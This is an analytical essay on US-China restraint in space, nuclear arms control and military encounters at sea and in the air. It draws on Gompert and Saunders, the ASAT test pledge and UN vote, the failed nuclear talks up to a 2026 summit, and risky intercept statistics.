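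Verification was the central problem in space. A missile that can hit a satellite looks much like one that intercepts other missiles, and neither country would give up missile defence research or large rockets to satisfy the other. Lasers and electronic attacks can disable a satellite without destroying it, so they are even harder to monitor. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on anti-satellite limits in the 1970s, partly because they could not settle what counted as an anti-satellite weapon or how to verify compliance. A country could also keep developing a weapon without deploying it, then quickly abandon a treaty and deploy it.

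Gompert and Saunders thought arms control "patently impossible" for cyber weapons. The same skills serve attack and defence, private companies hold much of the technology, and the weapons are constantly changing software.

A promise not to strike first avoids these difficulties because nobody needs to count anything. The other side learns of a breach when the attack comes. But each country keeps the means to break its promise, so the promise is only as reliable as the reasons for keeping it.

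### What they expected of trust

Gompert and Saunders wrote that the two governments could count on restraint in a crisis "only if it rests squarely on mutual deterrence based on fear of retaliation". They argued that trust might grow later, as the governments kept pledges, gave notice of launches and held talks, and might eventually partly replace fear as a reason for restraint. They were not perfectly consistent. In explaining why American politics made their plan hard to start, they described it as "premised on the idea that China can be trusted", a premise that most of the book tries to avoid.

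Gompert and Saunders argued that promises of restraint are useful even if fear is what prevents attacks in a crisis and neither country is likely to attack the other's satellites in calm times. Deterrence can fail through miscalculation, they said, and two governments that have told each other what they would regard as an attack are less likely to start a war by accident. Promises might also save money. Gompert and Saunders estimated that without restraint the United States could spend an extra $200 billion over ten years on missile defence, spare satellites and its cyber forces, and still not be safe.

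Perhaps the best argument for the pledges is that negotiating them would make political leaders consider whether attacking satellites is wise. A military can keep a plan for such an attack for years without any political leader thinking through what would follow. To negotiate a pledge, Chinese and American leaders would each have to ask whether a military advantage in the first days of a war was worth risking the satellites on which their own economy depends.

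### The objections they conceded

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has good military reasons to strike first in space. In a war over Taiwan, American ships and aircraft would be fighting an ocean away from home and would need satellites to find targets, guide weapons and coordinate. Chinese forces would be close to their own coast and could make more use of cables and land lines. Gompert and Saunders acknowledged that the PLA might see an attack on American satellites as its best chance of avoiding defeat. The PLA has remained interested in such attacks since then. *Latest “Space Threat Fact Sheet” & Annex from Headquarters Space Force Intelligence* (Erickson, 2025) reproduces US Space Force intelligence material that quotes PLA academics on the need to "blind and deafen the enemy".

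They replied that China would come to need satellites just as badly. Its missiles and submarines threaten American aircraft carriers only if it knows where the carriers are, and the farther out the carriers stay, the more it must rely on satellites to find them. But when both militaries depend on satellites, each can gain by shooting first. If American commanders expected an attack, they might first bomb launch sites and tracking stations on the Chinese mainland, which would spread a war in space to the ground. Mutual vulnerability deters a government only if it can expect to keep its satellites by holding back.

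Many satellites serve both armies and businesses, so a strike meant to confuse a fleet could also cut off civilian communications and navigation. For that reason, Gompert and Saunders rejected a ban that protected only civilian satellites. They thought the United States would be better off keeping its own access to space than taking away China's.

To persuade Beijing to accept mutual restraint, Gompert and Saunders recommended that Washington build effective anti-satellite and cyber weapons and make clear that it would use them to retaliate. This follows from their reliance on fear, but it could easily backfire. A Chinese government that already suspected the United States of planning a first strike would see new American weapons as confirmation. Gompert and Saunders admitted that China might speed up its own programme in response.

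Japan and South Korea might also object that China could be more willing to start a local war if it no longer feared that the war would spread to space, networks or nuclear weapons. Strategists call this decoupling. Gompert and Saunders thought that, in the worst case, Japan might accommodate China or build strategic weapons of its own. They argued that the United States should deter a conventional attack with conventional forces, and that its threats to escalate were losing credibility with or without an agreement. Their point about credibility is persuasive for nuclear threats. But relying on conventional deterrence would place heavy demands on American forces in a region where, as they acknowledged, the balance was shifting towards China.

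### Tests, debris and the American pledge

The United States and China have never exchanged the three pledges, so events in space can test only the reasoning behind the proposal.

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own defunct weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 2,700 pieces of debris, according to the Space Force material. Fragments in orbit move so fast that even a small one can wreck a satellite, and they are as dangerous to the country that made them as to any other. The United States shot down one of its own failing satellites in 2008 and described this as a safety measure. India destroyed a satellite in 2019. Russia destroyed one in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *U.S. To Abstain From ASAT Tests In Call For Space Norms* (2022). The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities*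 (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

China is not publicly known to have destroyed another satellite since 2007, but it has continued testing. Gompert and Saunders mention a Chinese rocket that hit a fast-moving object in space in January 2010. In July 2014 the US government accused China of a non-destructive anti-satellite test, which Beijing called a missile defence test. This illustrates their point about verification, because the same launch could have been either kind of test.

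On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the earth's surface straight to their target. The White House announcement, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), called on other countries to do the same. A second White House statement, *Vice President Kamala Harris Announces New Commitment in Effort to Establish Norms* (2022), pointed to Russia's test in November 2021 and China's in 2007.

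The United States gave up very little by making the promise. It may still build and keep anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting a satellite, develop lasers and jammers, and use any of these in a war. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, reports that the Defense Department was among the pledge's earliest supporters. A senior official from an allied country told Sooi that Washington wanted to keep some flexibility in space, and that the drafters of the later UN resolution took this into account when they specified tests that were both "destructive" and "direct-ascent".

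The narrow wording also made the American pledge easy to check. Gompert and Saunders had doubted that a moratorium on testing could work, because it would be hard to define, verify and enforce. The pledge covers only tests that break up satellites, which leave debris that other countries can track. The SALT negotiators had likewise limited only what reconnaissance satellites could see.

### Why China voted no

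The United States then took the idea to the United Nations. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved an American draft by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions, according to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. The full Assembly adopted it on 7 December 2022 by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites, only the United States voted for it. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge themselves, but China, Russia and India had not.

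China's main stated objection was that the measure was voluntary. It wanted a binding treaty first, and had already drafted one with Russia to ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. The resolution is not binding (Foye and Hernández, 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*). But it also asked states to contribute to "legally binding instruments" against an arms race in space (Via Satellite, 2022), so a government could have supported it as a first step. China, Russia and five other states had called the pledge a step in the right direction, though insufficient.

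Chinese diplomats also complained that the resolution did not mention the development, production, deployment or use of anti-satellite weapons. The complaint was accurate, and reasonable given that the text was presented as a contribution to peace in space. But each government preferred a rule that would restrict the other more. Gompert and Saunders had observed that Beijing's campaign against weapons in space was aimed at American missile defence and possible weapons in orbit, and did not cover the ground-based missiles that China was developing.

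China also argued that the United States had finished its own tests and now wanted to stop everyone else. This argument has some force coming from Iran, but much less from China, which carried out a destructive test a year before the Americans shot down their satellite in 2008. China objected to the American language of "responsible" and "irresponsible" behaviour, which it saw as a way to condemn conduct that no law forbids.

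Sooi's Chinese interviewee was more candid. He or she said that countries which already have the weapon have no technical reason to test it again, and that international pressure and legal liability discourage them anyway. But such a country might still want to test if it faced a severe threat, to show its determination. On this view, the resolution was an attempt to take that option away from America's rivals. The interviewee added that it was very hard for either China or the United States to support the other's initiatives, and that the bigger danger in space was the lack of "mutual trust or strategic understanding" among the powers. One interview from an eight-week project cannot establish why Beijing voted as it did, but the account would explain why a government that seems not to want another destructive test still won't promise to forgo one.

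Contact over possible collisions has been easier. For years the Americans wrote to China when two satellites looked likely to come too close, and then moved their own. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said that China's space agency had initiated contact for the first time, offering to move its satellite if NASA's stayed where it was. Both sides had been less cooperative in December 2021. China complained to the UN then that its space station had twice had to avoid satellites from the American company SpaceX, and Washington replied that the risk had not been high enough to require a warning. These exchanges need very little trust, because nobody gains from an accidental collision and each side can see whether the other's satellite has moved.

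### Debris, deterrence or lack of need

Deterrence is the weakest explanation for the restraint on destructive tests. A country that blows up its own satellite in peacetime has attacked nobody, so fear of retaliation gives it no reason to stop. A government that relies on deterrence may even want to test, so that others know the weapon works. According to Sooi's Chinese interviewee, India tested in 2019 to show that it belonged among the space powers. Deterrence may have helped prevent attacks on satellites, but the central claim of *The Paradox of Power* remains untested because China and the United States have not fought a war that would have given either much reason to attempt one.

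Gompert and Saunders expected Chinese leaders to become more receptive to restraint in space as China's own vulnerability increased, but this prediction has not held up well so far. By the end of 2022 China had several hundred satellites, up from 47, and it still opposed a non-binding call to end one kind of test.

The harm from debris explains more, because it gives every country with satellites a reason to avoid destructive tests whatever its rivals do. It also fits the kind of testing China is known to have done since 2007. But it does not rule out a test by a government that wants the result badly enough. Russia carried one out in 2021, when there were Russian cosmonauts in orbit.

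Most of the restraint probably required little sacrifice, because both countries had already shown that they could hit a satellite and could keep improving their missiles by firing them at other targets. Much of it therefore hardly counts as restraint. The debris from hitting satellites also gave them a reason to avoid tests they no longer needed. The United States has declared a commitment, but nothing suggests that China's conduct depends on it, so China's side looks more like unilateral restraint than a tacit bargain.

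If this is right, the restraint is least secure in a crisis, when it would matter most. During a crisis over Taiwan, the Chinese government might again see a destructive test as a useful way to warn Washington off, and it has not promised to refrain from one.

The concern about debris may also have made deterrence harder. Gompert and Saunders predicted that it would increase interest in jamming, lasers and other ways of disabling satellites without breaking them up, and noted that an attacker using these methods might escape blame. Other countries can usually trace a missile to its launch site, but when a satellite stops working, the victim could need days to find out whether it was attacked or simply failed. In the repeated game, this longer lag before retaliation makes a first strike more tempting.

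## The attempt to start nuclear arms talks

Washington and Beijing could both stop blowing up satellites without losing much. Nuclear forces are harder to restrain, because the United States has thousands of warheads that it does not want to give up, while China is still building the force it wants. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all tried to start nuclear talks with Beijing. By December 2026 these efforts had produced little more than a short-lived consultation and a promise of dialogue with no set date.

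### From an empty seat to a suspended consultation

The Obama administration proposed talks between the two militaries on strategic stability, a situation in which neither side has much reason to strike first or rush to build more weapons. The talks never got started, according to Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In his first term, Trump wanted a treaty that would limit Chinese forces as well as Russian and American ones. Starting in 2019, his officials pressed Beijing to join, and in June 2020 they set a place for China at their talks with Russia in Vienna. No Chinese delegation came, and Beijing called the gesture "US performance art".

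The Biden administration made more limited requests. When American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for what China called "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation, the Americans pushed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes little progress. Officials met again in January 2024, this time with military representatives. That April, *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) reported that China had relaxed its stance on bilateral talks, but in July China suspended the consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

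### The end of New START and the Shenzhen summit

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers (Kimball, 2026, *On Nuclear Disarmament*). Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the main limits for another year, but Trump did not take up the offer (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). His administration wanted a new agreement that included China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*).

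The United States sent conflicting signals even on the treaty's last day. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, recalls a report early that day that it had reached an understanding with Russia to discuss updating the treaty over the next six months. Later that day, Trump announced that he would not extend the treaty and wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. The United States let its remaining limits on Russia lapse while seeking limits on China that it had little prospect of getting. Russia's suspension of its participation in 2023 had already made the loss less significant, but the day's events would not have reassured a Chinese official who doubted that Washington could stick to a policy.

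The two governments also began to quarrel over nuclear testing. The United States had last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, and China's last announced test was in 1996. In October 2025, shortly before he met Xi, Trump ordered testing to resume, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). In a speech in Geneva the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out a secret explosive test in June 2020. Beijing denied it. A very small underground explosion is hard to detect from abroad, so neither government can easily prove its case. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that states must honour their commitments not to test (Xinhua, 2026, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*).

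Trump hoped to begin three-way arms control when he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Beijing resisted making it the centrepiece of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's historic meeting with Xi, Putin headlines Asia trip* (2026). In their declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on reducing their arsenals. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

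The sentence about nuclear war was not new. Reagan and Gorbachev had used it, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022 in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (The White House, 2022). The promise of a three-way dialogue was a small shift for China, which had refused to join talks with the United States and Russia in Vienna, but China agreed to discuss risks rather than numbers of weapons.

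Trump said cuts would be difficult for the United States too. On his way home, he told Reuters that Xi shared his belief in the concept of limits, but that it was hard for anyone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say "we'll give up half". He called it "a very hard thing for me as a president to do" (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China*). He and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

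### Six American warheads for every Chinese one

The Arms Control Association estimated that China had around 620 nuclear warheads in July 2026, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*. In November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations gave figures of 3,700 for the United States, 4,400 for Russia and about 600 for China (Portal Obronny, *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*). News reports often put the American total at about 5,000 because they include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. All the Chinese figures are outside estimates, since Beijing does not publish its own.

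China's arsenal is growing quickly. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put it at about 410 warheads in 2023, which implies an increase of roughly 70 a year since then. The Pentagon projects more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, and China would have to add at least 85 a year to reach that number.

With such unequal forces, there is no obvious way to set a fair limit. The table applies four possible rules to stockpiles of 3,700 and 620.

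| Rule | United States | China | Likely objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both freeze | 3,700 | 620 | Beijing would stop growing and accept a sixfold American lead |
| Both cut by half | 1,850 | 310 | The lead would stay the same, with fewer Chinese warheads left to survive an attack |
| Both stay under 1,550 | At most 1,550 | At most 1,550 | Washington would cut by 58% while Beijing could more than double its force |
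| The United States cuts to China's level | 620 | 620 | Washington would give up 83% of its stockpile, with Russia still at 4,400 |

Halving both forces could hurt China far more than the United States, even though the cut looks fair. Suppose, using invented figures, that a surprise attack destroys 90% of either country's warheads and that the attacker's missile defences can stop 30 of those fired in return. China would now have 62 warheads left after an American attack, and 32 would get through. If both countries had first cut their forces by half, China would have 31 left and only one would get through. The United States, attacked in the same way, would still be able to land 155. A cap can therefore lock in the weaker country's numerical disadvantage and may also leave it unable to retaliate.

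American officials understand the objection. A US congressional commission concluded in 2023 that China would not agree to negotiations that "lock in U.S. or Russian advantages" (quoted in Kühn and Williams).

But unequal numbers don't rule out every limit. ECFR cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has. If he is right, China could accept that limit without giving up anything it is likely to build, and could even claim equal status with the United States. Its reluctance must then have something to do with the inspections and data exchanges that would come with such a limit.

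### Why Beijing values secrecy

Chinese officials present their nuclear policy as restraint. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson said that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and never takes part in an arms race (China Military Online, 2026, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*). Li told the UN that China's no-first-use policy had not changed, and that the state with the largest arsenal should first make "drastic and substantive reductions". Russia has the largest arsenal by most estimates, but Li clearly meant the United States, because he criticised the pursuit of "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", a phrase from Trump's national security strategy.

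In its 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government accepted the need to reduce nuclear risks. To do so, according to ECFR, it proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council adopt no first use. Critics call such a pledge unenforceable. It would also require far more of Washington than of Beijing, since the United States reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first to defend its allies.

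No first use also gives China a reason for secrecy. A country that promises not to strike first needs enough of its missiles to survive an attack to make retaliation certain. A large force can survive because the enemy can't destroy all of it, but a small one depends more on staying hidden. Portal Obronny, a Polish defence website, argues that exchanging data would give an opponent targeting information, and that China's resistance to limits comes from its doctrine, not negotiating tactics. This is the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman described.

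American missile defences add to the worry, because they could stop the few missiles that survived. In May 2025 China and Russia criticised Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, in the *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). They objected that it would upset the balance between offensive and defensive weapons, and that it included plans to disable missiles before launch (Daily Pakistan, *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*). Accurate conventional missiles and wide-area surveillance with AI also threaten hidden launchers, and Asia Times notes that current arms control proposals cover neither technology. Even if Beijing signed a limit on warheads, its own force could become easier to destroy every year.

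Thornton thinks secrecy also serves China in a dispute over Taiwan. If American leaders knew exactly what China could do and how it would respond, they might take greater risks. Beijing believes uncertainty has worked well so far, and is sceptical when Americans ask it to be more open but offer nothing in return.

Secrecy has drawbacks that Chinese officials seldom acknowledge. American planners who can't see the limits of a build-up will probably assume a large one and ask for more weapons or better defences, which is what Beijing fears. China's argument from the size of its arsenal also weakens as it adds warheads, because 620 warheads are harder to call a minimum than 410 were, unless the threat to the force has grown at the same rate.

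### Whether China mainly wants freedom to build

Many American officials and analysts think that Beijing uses these arguments to protect its build-up. Trachtenberg believes that Chinese leaders have abandoned minimal deterrence, and cites a former head of US Strategic Command who called the expansion "breathtaking" and a "strategic breakout". Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to walk away from it, to win concessions. Beijing tried this when it suspended talks in July 2024, but it didn't work very well, because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

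China's weapons don't show whether its government wants only to survive a first strike. A government with that aim would invest in weapons that are hard to find, and would stop when it had enough. The submarine-launched missile that China tested in July 2026 is that kind of weapon. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that such a test would indicate a move towards a "significantly more survivable" force at sea. But a government that wanted superiority or freedom of action would also want good submarines. The two would act differently only once the force was secure, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how many weapons it would regard as enough.

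Thornton offers a more ordinary reason for Beijing's lack of interest. American and Soviet leaders negotiated partly because both wanted to slow rapidly growing military spending. Chinese leaders do not think they are in an arms race, and they see America's much larger military budget as a long-term strategic mistake that they have little wish to help it avoid. In the repeated game, Beijing may be fairly content with its payoff from rivalry. Johnson's argument to Kosygin that both countries would waste colossal sums would do little to persuade Beijing, which thinks only the United States is wasting money.

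Some Chinese military writers describe arms control as a struggle in which strong states protect their advantages and try to restrict weaker ones. Kühn and Williams report that some scholars have found a similar attitude in Chinese policy, with Beijing treating American proposals for bilateral talks as a way to undermine China's deterrent. The military texts are limited evidence of Beijing's approach, however, because "struggle" is a common word in the Communist Party's vocabulary and diplomats handle most of the negotiations. The view also isn't unique to China, since the Nixon administration looked for advantage in arms control too.

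China's record suggests that these writers describe its attitude to one kind of agreement better than its attitude to arms control in general. It takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arrangements on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation, but avoids bilateral agreements that limit particular weapons. When it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but China stopped its announced tests even though the ban plainly favoured the side with more test data. It therefore did not see every such rule as a trap. Chinese leaders have historically been more comfortable with declarations of intent and rules of behaviour than with numerical limits and detailed inspection.

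### How much distrust explains

China's dealings with Russia help to separate the effect of distrust from that of the other obstacles. Russia has even more warheads than the United States, but it is on much better terms with China and does not arm Taiwan. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, but not to limit their nuclear forces. China has rebuffed calls for a similar notification agreement with the United States. This suggests that unequal numbers are enough to discourage a cap even between friendly governments, and that political hostility prevents a modest agreement on launches. The comparison is imperfect because Russia has not pressed China for limits as the United States has.

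Taiwan mostly explains the timing of the breakdown. The United States sold arms to the island before, during and after the consultations, so the sales alone can't explain why Beijing was willing to talk in November 2023 but not in July 2024. China could protest by suspending the talks without losing much, because it had gained little from them and Washington valued them more. Ending arms sales might well bring Chinese officials back to the talks, but it would not make them more willing to accept inspectors or a cap.

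Missile defence would be a problem even if Beijing believed every American promise, because the United States is building Golden Dome openly. Washington could offer to limit it, but Chinese officials would remember that George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying. They would worry that a later president would abandon the limit, and they say much less about the danger that the United States would secretly cheat on it. Cheating is a greater concern in Washington, which could not count Chinese warheads without Beijing's help.

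Distrust of each other's aims underlies all of this. Britain and France have fewer warheads than China, and American missile defences don't frighten them, because they do not expect an American attack. If Beijing felt the same way, it would have much less to hide and unequal numbers would hardly matter. But talks cannot realistically depend on that kind of trust. Smaller forces, limits on missile defence or safer ways of counting weapons could each reduce what China risks by negotiating, even if its view of American aims stayed the same.

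### Why Beijing gives notice of some launches

In September 2024, two months after it suspended the consultations, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It told Washington and several other governments beforehand. It also gave notice before it tested a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the missile carried a dummy warhead and that China warned Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

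China gives up very little by issuing these warnings. Other countries would detect the launch within minutes anyway, so a warning reveals hardly anything about where China keeps its missiles or how many it has. The warnings also protect China, since a government that mistook a test for an attack might retaliate. When China tests a missile partly to impress its rivals, it has no reason to hide the test.

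China also kept control over when and how to give notice. In 2026 it gave Washington only a few hours' notice of a submarine missile launch, which American officials considered below the standard of other established nuclear powers (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). New Zealand said it had two hours. Under their 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow must give each other at least 24 hours' notice. The Chinese defence ministry nevertheless presented its warning as evidence of "openness and transparency" (Global Times, 2026, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*).

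The State Department responded by asking China to commit to regular notification of all intercontinental missile and space launches. This would still require no inspectors and no limits on weapons, but Beijing could no longer decide each time whom to warn and how early, and it would have to keep warning Washington during a dispute over Taiwan. Beijing suspends talks to show displeasure, so it may not want to give up the option of withholding warnings. The commitment would help both countries most in a crisis, when a missile test would be easiest to misread. ECFR therefore considers a three-way notification agreement one of the more feasible next steps.

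Officials have also discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities. Mint, relaying a CNN report based on unnamed sources, writes that the Chinese side first raised the idea in 2026, mostly on the margins of meetings among the five permanent members of the Security Council. The possible sites include American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, and Washington has indicated it would discuss access to testing grounds. The talks are informal and have produced no agreement. China's interest is surprising because its government relies so heavily on secrecy, but a laboratory visit need not reveal where its missiles are. Visitors to a test site might learn something about the accusations of secret testing, though probably not enough to settle them if the host chose what to show.

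## Rules and hotlines for encounters at sea and in the air

American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet regularly in the South and East China Seas, and a collision could start a crisis that neither government wants. Preventing accidents should be one of the easier forms of restraint, since neither side has to give up weapons or accept inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea in 1972, while their navies were still preparing to fight each other.

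### What the Cold War navies agreed

In the late 1960s, Soviet and American ships sometimes bumped each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening moves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

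The agreement required ships to stay out of the other side's formations and to signal when manoeuvring close by. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at the bridge. Pilots had to approach with great caution, and each side gave three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping. The negotiators set no minimum distance, though the Soviets had wanted one. They also accepted that the two sides would spy on each other, so a ship watching another had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision but did not have to leave.

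The U.S. and Soviet navies passed complaints to each other through their attachés, and their officers met once a year to review the incidents. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the original talks took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs discussed practical matters away from political attention. The annual reviews were also practical and away from political attention, and they continued with little interruption in the early 1980s, when relations were very poor.

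The Soviet and American navies both had good reason to comply because each shadowed the other and noticed any breach at once. A captain who harassed the other side's ships could expect the same treatment soon afterward.

The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be where it was. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage that Moscow interpreted more narrowly than Washington did. Safety rules could not settle that dispute, which the two governments resolved in 1989 by agreeing on a common interpretation of the law.

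### From consultation to rules

Washington and Beijing began with meetings and added rules much later.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet-American Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding rules of conduct and a yearly review by the two navies | A minimum distance |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Regular Sino-American meetings on safety at sea and in the air | Rules for ships or aircraft |
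| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Common signals and a list of acts to avoid, for navies around the western Pacific | Legal force, and coverage of coast guards |
| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014 | Sino-American rules for ships, extended to aircraft in 2015, with a yearly assessment | Legal force |
| Memorandum on notifying major military activities, 2014 | A way for the two countries to tell each other about policies and exercises | A duty to announce any particular exercise |

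The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for ten days, as FlightGlobal recounts. The United States blamed the Chinese pilot's dangerous flying, while China said the American plane had turned into the fighter and should not have been spying there. China released the crew after the United States wrote it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

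The two militaries used the 1998 agreement to discuss the 2001 collision, meeting on Guam that September. But the agreement gave pilots no shared rules to follow, and the two governments did not agree on any until 2014. The texts of 2014 and 2015 cover much of the same ground as the Soviet-American agreement, but good drafting was not enough to make encounters safer.

### Whether Beijing wants the encounters to be safe

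Washington wants its ships and aircraft to operate safely near China, while Beijing would rather they stayed away. After maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance" and the use of freedom of navigation as a pretext for undermining China's security, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

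The two governments also interpret the law of the sea differently. The United States holds that any country may conduct surveillance beyond a coastal state's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

From Beijing's point of view, rules that make surveillance flights safer may lead the United States to fly more of them. American officials say Chinese officials have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Risky intercepts make the flights more dangerous, which might persuade Washington to send fewer. Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance." It works only if a collision is possible, so a government that uses it will not want to remove all the danger.

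This argument is coherent but has weaknesses. The rules do not stop Chinese fighters from following an American plane at a safe distance, so Beijing can still watch it and object. A collision would also harm China, as one did in 2001. The United States has repeatedly said that it will keep flying, which suggests that the danger has gained Beijing little.

American proposals are not neutral either. Kühn and Williams recommend what they call behavioural arms control, informal measures that address risky actions instead of numbers of weapons. But they acknowledge the problem of who decides which behaviour is responsible. A rule that every aircraft must keep a safe distance mostly protects American planes near China, because Chinese planes seldom fly near the United States.

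The Soviet navy had more to gain from its agreement with the United States than China does, because it sailed the same oceans as the Americans and often watched them too. China is moving slowly in that direction. It sent an intelligence ship to observe an American-led exercise off Hawaii in 2014. In July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers made their first joint flight into the zone off Alaska where the United States asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The more China does this, the more its crews will need the protection of the rules. But geography will keep the burden unequal for a long time, because the most likely places for a war are all close to China.

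### More than 180 risky intercepts

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said that there had been more than 180 incidents with American aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. Chinese pilots had flown recklessly, come too close, or released flares or chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. Including incidents with allies and partners, the total was nearly 300, according to a U.S. Air Force account of his remarks. Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations* quotes the same figure from the Pentagon's annual report on China, over 180 "coercive and risky air intercepts", which averages seven or eight a month. In one case the two aircraft were only three metres apart.

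All of these figures come from the Pentagon, which was trying to draw attention to the problem. American officials described the flights as risky but did not call most of them "unsafe", a term they save for the worst cases, according to the broadcaster Tegna. The Pentagon released images and videos of 15 incidents, about one in twelve (ASPI, *China’s air and maritime coercion*), so outsiders can judge only those for themselves. Its officials had said in June 2023 that the "vast majority" of military aircraft encounters around the world were safe and professional (Garamone, *Defense Leaders See Increase in Risky Chinese Intercepts*), but the Pentagon did not say how many encounters there had been altogether. More flights on either side could therefore explain some of the increase, though probably not such a steep one.

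The intercepts nearly stopped in late 2023. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco that November, and about a month later Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said he had seen no close intercepts or dangerous acts since the meeting (Bloomberg's *US Says China Curbs ‘Dangerous’ Military Acts After Xi Met Biden* (2023)). He may have been using a narrower definition than Ratner, but at the rate of the previous two years, a month without any would be very unlikely by chance. The decline seems to have started before the summit. KTVZ's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* dates it from an intercept in late October, when a Chinese fighter closed on a larger American aircraft at "uncontrolled excessive speed".

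The improvement has lasted, as far as anyone outside the two militaries can tell. The Pentagon, now the Department of War, confirmed that China had reduced risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023. Newsmax's *Chinese Fighters Flew Risky Maneuvers Near Taiwan Jets* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the reduction as significant and still in place in February 2026. In May, an analyst said in The Star's *As Five Eyes allies boost Taiwan Strait transits* (2026) that there had been few dangerous encounters since the summit. None of these statements includes a new count to compare with the 180. In the spring of 2026, however, the head of American defence intelligence told Congress that dangerous Chinese manoeuvres in the air and at sea were continuing (UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*). He was speaking about other countries'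 forces in general, so he may have meant American allies.

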